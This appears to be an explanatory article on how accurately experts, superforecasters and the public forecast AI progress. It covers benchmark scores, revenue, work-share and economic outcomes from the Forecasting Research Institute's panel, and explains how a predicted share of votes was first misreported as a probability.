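On FrontierMath, the experts' forecast for 2025 was reasonable. The typical expert thought there was an even chance that the score would fall between 23% and 41%. The result was within that range but above the public's (20% to 35%). The long-range forecasts did much worse. The typical expert gave only a 25% chance that the score would pass 93% by the end of 2030, and it passed that level more than four years before then.

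A straight-line extrapolation of earlier scores would have been more accurate than any of the groups' forecasts. By the time the panel made its forecasts, the best score had risen from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. Adding the same number of points each month gives about 34% for the end of 2025 and 77% for the end of 2027, both higher than the experts' medians. Even this extrapolation would not have reached 94% until late 2028.

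Participants who expected a slowdown argued that the easy gains were over and that language models lack the creativity for advanced mathematics. Doubts about creativity also lowered forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd attributes part of his own error to counting percentage points. On a test where AI's score grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so early scores look less impressive than they are.

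Short-term forecasts were also mostly accurate in another survey. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right on FrontierMath and fairly close on most other tests, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

The panel's programming forecast was clearly too low, but the miss looks worse than it was because the test was short enough for one strong model to overturn a five-year forecast within weeks. The panel answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, a result the experts had not expected until the end of 2030. A reader of that report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the experts' 14% meant two solved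 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd gives a higher result of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

The time-horizon forecasts looked too low almost immediately. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published the result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and within 24 minutes of the superforecasters' median. In October, Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track.

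Todd reports only the superforecasters' revenue forecast. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast faster growth, to $225 billion for the leading AI companies, but thinks that may prove too high.

Most participants expected AI to assist with 4% of American working time in 2025, and Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%. But the organisers had given them a starting figure of 2% for 2024 from an early version of an economics paper, which a later version revised to about 4.1%. Participants expected the share to double, while on the revised figures it rose by about 40%. They underestimated the level because their starting figure was too low, and they overestimated the growth. Scoring only the level would count this as another case of people underestimating AI.

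Nearly everyone correctly forecast that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, so that forecast does little to distinguish the groups.

The panel's forecasts only partly support Todd's ranking. The public predicted less progress than the experts wherever both medians are available, and the gap was widest on the long-range mathematics forecasts. But superforecasters gave much the same answers as experts on mathematics and slightly higher ones on time horizons. The 2022 tournament is still the better evidence that superforecasters expect too little from AI. None of these results can show which group would forecast better if progress stalled.

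### When a share of votes became a probability

In the first wave, participants read three scenarios for AI in 2030. In "slow", AI is a capable assistant. In "moderate", it handles nearly any freelance software project of up to five days. In "rapid", it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in weeks. The organisers then asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario fitted best. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid".

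The institute first reported this as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. Readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, because a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Three invented experts could all give the same answer while holding very different beliefs:

| What the expert believes | Expected share choosing "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes |
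|---|---|---|
| Exactly 23% of members will choose it | 23% | 0% |
| There is a 23% chance that everyone chooses it, and otherwise nobody does | 23% | 23% |
| There is a 40% chance that 55% choose it, and otherwise 2% do | 23% | 40% |

The original report was correct only for the second expert. Even that expert might have given a different answer, because people asked for a single number may give the most likely value instead of the average, and the most likely share in the second row is zero.

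The organisers asked this way because they can count votes in 2030 and pay whoever predicted them best, whereas nobody can look up whether AI progress was "rapid". The Wave 8 question about artificial general intelligence can also be scored by counting votes, and it avoids the error because it asks for the probability that *more than half* of the panel will agree.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the paper and the announcement, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction also affects the comparison between groups, because respondents were predicting how a panel would vote rather than the pace of progress itself. The average answer for "rapid" was 14% among superforecasters and 26% among the public, and Murphy and colleagues describe this as one of the few cases where the public expected faster progress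 than experts. But some members of the public may have had no idea and split the votes roughly equally three ways, which would pull their answers towards 33%.

The first version of the paper describes the slow scenario as a plateau close to current levels, yet in that scenario AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. People who expected almost no progress still had to choose it as the best match, so the 28% of votes that experts assigned to it cover anything from stagnation to considerable progress.

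A later wave led to another dispute over wording. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, objects to the institute's summary of their views on when AI would beat them at forecasting. It argues that "bullish" is the wrong word and that the full report is more nuanced. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the value of human forecasters, but the scenario question shows that its advice to read the full report is sound.

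### Forecasting the economy in two steps

A companion study of the economy surveyed similar groups: economists, people in AI industry and policy, superforecasters and the public. It separates forecasts of how fast AI will advance from forecasts of what a given advance would do to growth, productivity, employment and inequality. A single forecast of economic growth mixes the two together.

The separation matters because two people can make the same growth forecast for different reasons. Suppose one economist gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance and thinks it would raise annual growth to 8%, while another gives it a 60% chance and thinks growth would reach only 3%. If both expect 2% growth without rapid progress, both will forecast 2.6% overall. News of a breakthrough in AI should make the first economist raise that forecast sharply and the second only slightly.

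Wave 10, the latest with published results, ran from June to July 2026 and used the same two-step approach. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected rapid AI progress to raise growth in advanced economies from about 2% a year to 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. For developing economies, the median forecast was close to 6%, about their growth rate in the 2000s. Some participants feared that robots would bring factories back to rich countries, so that poorer ones could no longer develop through manufacturing as others had.

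These forecasts are far more cautious than some AI company leaders' public statements. In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The panel's median expert expected the number of American white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend had continued. Murphy and colleagues point out that participants forecast the number of jobs, not how much of any change AI would cause.

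Participants expected AI to improve health more than happiness. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Most groups forecast that average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, would rise to only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced. Participants noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had changed it much.

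The public and the superforecasters expected deaths from disease to differ less between slow and rapid AI progress than the experts did. This suggests a second reason for the public's generally lower forecasts. Besides expecting AI to advance more slowly, the public may expect each advance to change less. Finding out which matters more would require comparing the groups' answers to each question under the same scenario, which the two-step design makes possible.
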